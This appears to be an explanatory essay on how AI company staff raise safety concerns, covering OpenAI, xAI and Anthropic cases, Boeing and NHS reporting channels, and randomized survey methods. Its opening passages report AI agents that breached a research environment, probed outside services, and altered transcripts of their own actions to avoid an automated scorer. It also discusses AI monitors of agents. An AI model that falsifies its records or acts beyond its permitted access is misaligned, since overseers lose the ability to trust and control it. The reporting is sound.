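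METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, too many for people to have read. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, just to read them. Companies therefore need AI to monitor AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI already uses AI to sort almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them.

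A monitoring model has no career or shares to lose, so those risks shouldn't stop it from reporting a problem. It could check the version label on every test record, which no engineer has time to do. But if it wrongly classes a problem as harmless, there may be no human witness who could disagree. The records it checks may also be false. Forlini reports that the agents altered transcripts of their own actions because they expected an automated scorer to mark them down for cheating.

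OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour will be a harder test.

Outsiders may also find out about an incident before employees do, the reverse of what usually happens in hazardous industries. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of another attack, on the software repository RubyGems, only after an outside safety group had found it (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). An independent researcher in Germany traced further probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May.

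A company that releases agents, even by accident, has to listen to outsiders as well as staff. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. After researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed a way into its systems in July, its security chief told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September another researcher, Patrick Wardle, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. According to DT Next, his report stalled in the official programme until he contacted the security chief and friends at the company.

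## What happened when AI employees raised safety concerns?

Only a few of the AI employees who have raised safety concerns are known by name. In most of their cases, the employee has given a detailed account and the company has replied with a sentence or two about confidential information. OpenAI's record is the longest, and it begins with board members who had the power to dismiss its chief executive.

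### What OpenAI's directors say they weren't told

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. They gave no examples at the time, but six months later Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave some in a podcast interview, which Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) summarises. She said that the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's venture capital fund. Some executives had also told the board they couldn't trust him, though many had been afraid to come forward.

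On Toner's account, the board had authority over Altman but got most of its information from him. The directors were afraid of him too, and kept their plans secret until they acted. This made the dismissal look sudden to the staff. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the vast majority of them threatened to quit unless Altman returned. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI's Boardroom Conflict*, their letter was also signed by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Altman returned within a week, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director left the board.

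The staff had money at stake, because their shares could be worth millions if the company kept growing. But they may also have been angry about a decision that nobody had explained to them.

OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner by citing a law firm's review, which found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. This finding is compatible with her complaint, which was about candour. The ChatGPT example may sound worse than it was, since OpenAI launched it as a "research preview" and few people expected it to become so popular. Her point about the fund is better documented, because OpenAI ended Altman's ownership of it in April 2024.

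### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He says he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was far too weak, and got little response. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so. The company dismissed him in April 2024.

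Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and that it wasn't clear what either had leaked. Aschenbrenner says he had sent some outside researchers a document that contained nothing secret, as his colleagues often did, and that OpenAI would only have warned him if he hadn't written the memo. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he describes an interview in which a lawyer asked whether his team was loyal to the company and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. He was one of very few employees who hadn't signed the letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI didn't comment to Transformer, but later said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

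Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a genuine rule about sharing documents but enforce it mainly against people who have annoyed its leaders. It would help to know how OpenAI treated someone who had shared a similar document but had never written to the board. Izmailov may be the closest comparison, since nobody has reported that he sent the board a warning. His dismissal slightly favours OpenAI's account, but he had also worked on safety, and what he shared isn't public either.

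### Jan Leike's resignation and the exit agreements

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that he wanted the company to spend much more effort preparing for its next generations of models. OpenAI's leaders replied that they weren't sure when those models would meet their safety standard, and that it was fine if this delayed a release. They also closed Leike's team and said they were redistributing its work across the company.

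In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, so figures on how much the team actually received would largely settle part of his complaint.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million.

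The engineer already owned $2 million in shares, which made it easier for her to leave. Once she left, the company could no longer threaten to dismiss her, but under an agreement like OpenAI's, she could lose the shares if she refused to give up her freedom to criticise it.

After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports that OpenAI says it has since reversed the policy. Altman's second point is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company would also have had no reason to take back shares if the clause had worked and everyone who left had signed the agreement and kept quiet.

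Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect" as OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams gained influence over publication. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this information, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help employees much, they wrote, because it covers illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

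They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish critics through money they had already earned.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
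4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last request is the most demanding for a company, because employees would decide when to reveal its secrets. The signers limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. A company could therefore protect its secrets by creating a good process. But the signers didn't settle who would judge whether a process was adequate, and a company and a worried employee would often disagree.

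Platformer was sympathetic but found the letter short on detail. The only specific complaint Kokotajlo made to The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signers said confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. This is plausible, because an employee who is free to call her company reckless may still be unable to publish the test results that would support the charge. Without those details, outsiders couldn't use the letter to judge how dangerous OpenAI's conduct was.

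OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also set up an anonymous hotline. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI had withheld their names.

### Devin Kim's case against xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court on 9 June 2026. SpaceX is a defendant because it now owns xAI. The complaint gives an unusually full account of whom an AI employee says he warned and when, but it presents only his side, and no court has tested its claims.

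| Date | What Kim says he raised | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI was devoting too few resources to safety | Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor |
| January 2025 | The chatbot Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| June 2025 | A study with Hendrycks was finding political and racial bias in Grok | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger biological-risk tests and training to refuse dangerous questions | The head of a research team |
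| August 2025 | Grok discriminated against certain racial groups | xAI's lawyers, Ba and others, in a written report |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress on the safety project | Musk |

Kim alleges that Ba, a co-founder of the company, told him "AI safety is useless" and that AI would "kill us all anyway". On 15 September, three days after the meeting with Musk and shortly before a planned demonstration, Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim put Hendrycks on the phone, and Hendrycks objected. According to the complaint, Ba later gave Hendrycks several different reasons for the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no answer.

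The timing is suggestive, and some of the account should be easy to check. Kim's written report presumably still exists, and messages about the demonstration may too. Much of the rest depends on private conversations. Hendrycks could confirm several of them, but he directs the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim as its president the week before the suit. A jury would want to know about that connection, though it doesn't make his evidence false.

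The lawyers also overstate how far events confirmed Kim's warnings. He had warned that Grok treated racial groups differently and might help people build weapons. They say he was proved right in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. The incident supports Kim's general view that the model needed better safeguards, but it isn't quite what he predicted.

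If the complaint is accurate, Kim's message reached Musk, who had expected proper safety testing, but a manager between them could still remove Kim. Ba himself left xAI in February 2026. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company appears to have responded publicly since, and there appears to have been no ruling.

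### Shorter cases from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, wanted to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. AIWI records that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google said she then resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her.

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found he could get an AI image generator to produce violent and sexual pictures. He reported this internally and later wrote to US senators and the Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft said it had investigated his early report and that his technique didn't get past its safety filters. AIWI nonetheless lists changes to the product as an outcome of the case, and in March 2026 it recorded Jones as still working at Microsoft. His warning was easier to act on than Leike's because he could show anyone the pictures, and Microsoft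 could block them without rethinking its priorities.

In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". It is documented that she was dismissed after opposing the plans, but not why.

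### Exit, voice and loyalty

By 2026, AI staff were raising concerns in public and in large numbers. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, offers a useful way to understand why. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. His term includes public protest, so it is broader than the voice that Morrison studied. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving and keep trying voice for longer.

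Complaints can weaken when dissatisfied people are able to leave. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who cared most about bad service switched to lorries. The railways lost the people who would have complained most, and service stayed bad. An AI company could lose its critics in the same way if its most worried researchers resign one after another. But being able to leave can also give complaints more force, because managers pay more attention to people they could lose. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to defeat the directors.

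Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave some organisations. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools. Similarly, a researcher who resigns because AI might kill everyone is in no less danger afterwards. This gives her a reason to keep speaking after she leaves, which OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged. It also gives her a reason to stay, if she thinks the company would become more reckless without her. Hirschman saw this reasoning in American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign over it.

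By 2026, leaving had become an unusually credible threat for AI researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and reports an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. They may be claiming too much of the credit, because executives were also under political pressure and OpenAI says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies.

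### From a letter to a movement

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, AI workers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signers, shows how many withheld their names on the first day.

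| | Right to Warn, 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 13 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Anonymous signers | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Whom they addressed | AI companies | The US government |
| What they wanted | Freedom to report and criticise risks | Tools that would make a slowdown possible |
| Senior executives among them | None | Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others |

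The statement was easier to sign than the 2024 letter because it asked nothing of the signers' employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and said they wanted to be able to slow down later, under rules that also bound their rivals, rather than a pause. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers still stayed anonymous, even though some of the industry's most powerful people had signed under their own names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may not have wanted strangers to look them up.

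The list later grew to 1,386 signatories. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed it, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly explained why, combining exit with voice. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they should get there first because nobody else would be as careful. Their argument is close to Hirschman's reason for staying, applied to a whole company.

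Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly backed parts of his account without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

Executives responded within days, according to The Irish Times. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. These were significant concessions, but OpenAI's offer did not require it to slow down until its rivals agreed to do the same.

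Some staff wanted a more lasting way to apply pressure. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people to consider leaving, and urged those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that organised staff at rival companies could jointly refuse to build a design that made models harder to monitor, so each company would have less reason to fear a rival building it first. The post predicts that this leverage will shrink soon, as AI learns to do the researchers' jobs.

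Employees who organise don't always get the outcome they want. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes how Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in spring 2026, partly over reports that Google was about to sign a deal with the US defence department, but Google signed the deal anyway.

In another public resignation, David Robinson left OpenAI's safety systems team in late September and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

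### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

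OpenAI said that some of the conduct of three safety researchers it had fired involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers replied in an open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They denied leaking a story about new models that are harder to monitor.

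Wang gave a more specific account, summarised in UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. OpenAI had told her it fired her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it afterwards. She said she then opened a confidential message by accident and soon told the executive.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a note, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but didn't describe it. They also wrote that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

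According to Astral Codex Ten, the accusations were probably false and OpenAI was making an example of people after a leak. This is a guess, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private matters. Whoever is right, an OpenAI researcher who works with outside evaluators now knows that three people lost their jobs, but not what they did that she should avoid. That uncertainty undermines a just culture. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing anyone's case by specifying which material staff may show to evaluators and who has to approve it.

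*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and several thought executives did not grasp how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

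This and Marks's remark that senior people worry most could both be true, although they seem to conflict. An executive can believe that AI might kill everyone without knowing the results of recent tests.

### What the known cases leave out

AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22 that relate to AI safety or the frontier companies. In six of these, the whistleblower is known by name.

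| Whistleblower | Company | Concern | Route AIWI lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | Surveillance by an authoritarian state | Employer, then outside |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Risks of language models | Employer, then outside |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Unsafe cars | Employer, then outside |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent AI-generated images | Employer, then outside |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Algorithms that spread harmful content | Outside |
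| Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn group | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Suppressed knowledge of AI risks | Outside |

By this list, four of the six went to their employer first, although AIWI's newsletter says that all six did. The share among AI staff in general is probably higher, because when an employer fixes a problem promptly, the employee has no reason to go to a journalist and the case never reaches AIWI.

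The same filter makes companies look worse than they are. Suppose AI staff raise 1,000 concerns and managers deal with 900 of them properly. If ten of the 100 failures become public and only one of the successes does, outsiders will know of 11 cases. They might conclude that companies mishandle 91% of concerns, when the true figure is 10%. Beri and Baker's finding that most of the 30 famous whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation has the same limitation.

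Some of the worst failures are also missing from the public record, such as concerns from people who signed an exit agreement and kept quiet. The true picture is therefore not necessarily better than the public one.

AIWI's finding that every named case had some effect on the company is not very informative, because AIWI counted public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that attracted no scrutiny would be unlikely to become well known. AIWI also relied on public information and didn't ask the companies for their side.

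Anonymous cases are becoming more common. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 16 anonymous AI safety cases from March 2025 to February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. Six involved OpenAI and five xAI. Whistleblowers may also increasingly avoid raising concerns internally first. Someone who complains to her manager and then leaks the same complaint is easy to identify, and Astral Codex Ten calls doing this a classic mistake. If staff follow that reasoning, companies will lose their best chance to fix problems before the public hears about them.

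### Is open dissent a good sign?

To an outsider, public criticism from hundreds of employees could mean that their companies' culture is so bad that people have given up on raising concerns internally, or so open that they can disagree in public and keep their jobs. Edmondson's hospital error counts were ambiguous in much the same way.

An employee who publicly criticises her company under her own name probably isn't very afraid, but she may well think that raising concerns internally is futile. This describes much of what happened in 2026 fairly well. Hubinger and Marks openly criticised their company's preparations while leading teams there, which would be hard to imagine at a pathological organisation. The staff who told Axios in November that executives were out of touch seem to have lost faith in being heard, and they spoke anonymously.

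Famous researchers speaking openly is weak evidence about a company's culture, because being hard to replace protects them whatever their managers think of dissent. It would be more revealing if employees who are easy to replace, or who would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs, spoke just as freely.

Freedom to voice opinions about AI is different from freedom to share information. Korbak could say publicly that he was unhappy with OpenAI, and Balesni could post that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. OpenAI says it dismissed them over how they handled information. Freedom to share information often matters more for safety. The engineer with the wrong version label, for example, needs to be able to show someone the log, whether or not she can voice worries about AI in public.

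## How should a channel for raising concerns be designed?

The engineer with the mislabelled test needs to know who to show the log to, how soon that person must answer and whether the company will delay the launch. The company settles these questions when it designs its reporting channel, and a poor choice on any of them can cause it to miss a warning. Boeing and England's NHS both built channels for staff concerns, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how well those channels work.

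### Who receives the report

After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at Boeing. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, drew on over 250 interviews and more than 4,000 pages of company documents. It found that Boeing had several reporting systems and that staff didn't understand which to use or when. The company wanted them to use Speak Up, a programme it had launched in 2019, but staff doubted that it was anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager.

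Managers are a sensible first choice for hearing concerns, because they know the work and can often fix a problem the same day. But the panel found two weaknesses in Boeing's reliance on them. It couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard, so repeated complaints about the same part might each be treated as new. And managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also be assigned to investigate reports, including reports from their own part of the company. The panel recommended that Boeing log the concerns people raise informally and make investigations more independent.

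A separate safety office avoids the conflict of interest, though its staff may know less about the work. A board member can overrule the chief executive but may depend on the executive for information, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. An outsider is the most independent but also the least likely to have access to the logs. A company therefore needs more than one recipient, but having several can recreate the confusion at Boeing. One solution is to have a single entry point and let the person reporting choose who may see the report.

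In a short statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each one. Even if Boeing completes all of its recommendations, staff may still not trust Speak Up.

### England's guardians

The NHS relies on Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who offer health workers a confidential way to raise concerns outside their line management. There are more than 1,500 guardians. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), they received 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. As with hospital error counts, the increase could mean that workers trust the guardians more or have more problems to report, and the network may also have grown.

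Of the 18,113 cases brought to guardians from April to September 2025, only 12.2% were anonymous, so most people were willing to give a guardian their name. In 2.6% of cases, people indicated that they had suffered for speaking up. Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback, 74.1% said they would speak up again. But fewer than a third of cases produced feedback, and people with bad experiences may have been less likely to reply.

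A guardian can make sure that a concern reaches someone, but usually can't fix the problem. In the 2025 staff survey, 71.1% of respondents felt safe speaking up about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% expected action, an even wider gap than for concerns in general. Temporary workers also worry that they could lose future shifts if they speak up.

The National Guardian's Office, which supported the guardians, closed on 30 June 2026 after a government-commissioned review recommended moving its work elsewhere. Under NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England now provides basic training and advice, hospitals and other employers are responsible for their own guardians, and the Care Quality Commission checks speaking-up arrangements when it inspects hospital trusts. The national office's reviews of places where speaking up seemed to be failing have stopped. The standard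 NHS contract still requires organisations to have a guardian in 2026/27, as the National Guardian's Office confirmed in *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard Contract* (2025).

Some people NHS England consulted feared that guardians would hesitate to seek confidential advice from an authority above them. The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts expected a "chilling effect" on staff. NHS England says it will keep its advice to guardians separate from its work on whistleblowing cases. It is too early to tell whether this will reassure guardians.

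### What people may report

Some channels accept only reports of broken rules. The engineer might not get past the first question on such a channel's form, because there may be no broken rule to report. A channel that accepts reports of any possible risk would let her report the label without first finding someone to accuse.

A broad channel also attracts many reports that aren't directly about safety. NHS guardians accept concerns about anything that gets in the way of good care, and only 17% of their recent cases involved patient safety or quality, while 41.6% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour. Some of those behaviour cases matter for safety too, because a nurse who is afraid of a surgeon may not point out a mistake. But an AI company would need someone to sort reports quickly, so that a report of a doubtful safety test doesn't wait behind a complaint about a rude email.

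### Deadlines, pauses and appeals

A deadline for answering a concern is useful only if it falls before the decision the concern is about. Under the nuclear regulator's old target for answering a formal difference of opinion, the engineer would have got her answer months after the launch. The company also has to decide what happens when someone misses a deadline. If the case moves automatically to a more senior person, a manager can't block a warning by not answering it.

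Someone also needs the power to pause work while others investigate. Any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop the flying, but a company might fear that one nervous employee could stop everything. It can limit the disruption by pausing only the step that is hard to undo, which in the engineer's case is the release. Training, other tests and launch preparations can continue. If ten false alarms a year each paused a release for two days, the company would lose at most 20 days, and fewer if some pauses ended before the planned launch date.

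Someone who gains from an early launch shouldn't decide when to end the pause. The financial incentive to prioritise safety can be weak. The FAA's panel calculated that the product safety measure made up only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

An appeal protects against a reviewer who is honest but mistaken. The second reviewer should not report to the first, and should see the evidence itself, not just the first reviewer's summary. One appeal is probably enough. Without a limit, an employee who is wrong could delay a launch indefinitely, and managers would come to treat every objection as the start of a long fight.

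### Telling people the outcome

The panel found that Boeing didn't consistently tell employees what had happened to their reports. This makes reporting seem futile, and the company loses a chance to catch its own mistakes. If a reviewer closed the engineer's case and sent her the note "label corrected", she would see at once that he had fixed the record but left the final model untested. If he told her nothing, neither of them would discover the misunderstanding.

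Anonymous reporters can get an answer too if the channel gives each of them a code for a private mailbox where they can exchange messages with the investigator. In the aviation reporting system, they cannot get one.

### When only three people could know

Suppose only the engineer, one colleague and the head of testing have opened the log. When an anonymous report arrives about the version label, the head of testing will suspect the other two. If the engineer asked him about labels last week, he will suspect only her. Removing her name from the report does very little to protect her, because the information in it identifies her.

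Even if a report is kept secret, a company may be able to infer who made it from an auditor's behaviour, which is the problem *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) addresses. If an auditor investigates soon after an employee's report, and only a few people had the information, the company can guess who reported it. Richter and Kusner think this problem is especially serious for AI, because insiders are likely to notice many risks first.

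They propose that auditors choose their targets partly at random, so that a visit doesn't prove that anyone complained. They measure the protection by δ (delta), the most that a single report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. If δ is 0.1, seeing the audits adds at most five percentage points to the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report.

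Richter and Kusner propose keeping a running count of reports about each target, adding random noise to the counts, and auditing the target with the highest noisy count. If one target has far more reports than the rest, the auditor will usually still choose it. They prove that the simplest method, ignoring the reports some of the time and picking a target at random, barely works. With ten possible targets and a δ of 0.1, the auditor could choose the one with the most reports at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% if she always ignored the reports.

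But a method that hides whether a report exists can respond only slightly to that report. With a δ of 0.1, the engineer's warning could raise the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points, even if it was correct and the danger was severe.

A company can avoid this trade-off by auditing the test records before every launch. The auditors' arrival then doesn't reveal that anyone has raised a concern, and the engineer can tell them privately where to look. They would need to examine many other records just as closely, so that their interest in the ones the engineer pointed to didn't stand out.

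### Switching some answers at random

Randomness is more useful for finding out how common a problem is. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2019), examines how a manager can silence an employee by threatening to punish her if head office ever intervenes. If head office acts only after a complaint, its arrival proves that someone complained. In the paper, an authority that responds too strongly to complaints therefore stops receiving them.

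Their remedy is *garbling*, or deliberately adding noise to the information. In a yes-or-no survey, a computer leaves every "yes" unchanged but switches some of the "no" answers to "yes" at random. An employee whose recorded "yes" leaks can say the computer changed her answer. Staying silent also becomes less attractive, because a "no" may be recorded as a "yes" anyway.

Suppose the computer switches a fifth of the "no" answers. If a share *p* of employees truly answer "yes", the share of recorded "yes" answers will be, on average,

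*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

If 28% of the recorded answers are "yes", *p* = (0.28 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 10%. Among 1,000 employees, 100 said "yes" and the computer switched 180 of the other 900 answers to "yes", making 280 recorded "yes" answers. The probability that any one of them is genuine is therefore 100 ÷ 280, or about 0.36.

This protection is only partial. A manager who saw the records could rule out everyone marked "no", and his suspicion of anyone marked "yes" would rise from 10% to 36%. But if he punished people for being marked "yes", he would be wrong nearly two times out of three.

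The noise also makes the estimate less precise, especially in small groups. If 10 people in a company of 100 answered "yes" and the computer decided independently whether to switch each "no", the estimate would typically be off by about five percentage points. If the computer instead chose exactly 20 of the 100 people in advance and switched any "no" among them, the typical error would fall to about 1.5 points, but anyone who knew the exact number could learn more from leaked records.

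An older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, has the employee randomise her own answer. She might secretly roll a die, answer "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. But frightened people say "no" whatever the die shows, and once most people do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared the methods in laboratory experiments. Automatic switching produced more information than direct questions, but the die-rolling method also did much better than the theory predicted.

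### The trial in Bangladesh

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested automatic switching at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to answer with a fifth of "no" answers switched to "yes". Interviewers explained the switching to the second group before asking the questions.

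The researchers analysed 2,143 of the interviews. They excluded all 101 conducted by one interviewer who hadn't followed the procedure, and an interview with a worker under 18.

| Share of workers reporting | Asked directly | With switching (after correcting for it) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

These figures combine several versions of the survey. Compared with the most basic version, switching raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of threats by 45%. The first two percentages are so large partly because fewer than 2% of workers had reported either problem. In absolute terms, all three increases were between four and five percentage points.

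The researchers also tried having the interviewer chat with workers about family and hobbies first, and leaving out questions about their team and supervisor. Neither change clearly increased reporting by itself.

To check whether workers had said "yes" by mistake because the switching confused them, the researchers treated as "no" all recorded answers from the workers who got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, about 9% of the total. The increases shrank only slightly, to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The explanation of the switching also doesn't seem to have made the whole survey sound safer, because both groups answered a sensitive question about leave requests without any switching, and their answers didn't differ. This suggests workers understood which answers had the extra protection, although Boudreau and colleagues don't consider the matter settled.

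The trial also casts doubt on the common safeguard of waiting for a second complaint before acting. The researchers estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. A company that waited for two complaints would have missed most cases. It would also miss the wrong version label if only the engineer had noticed it.

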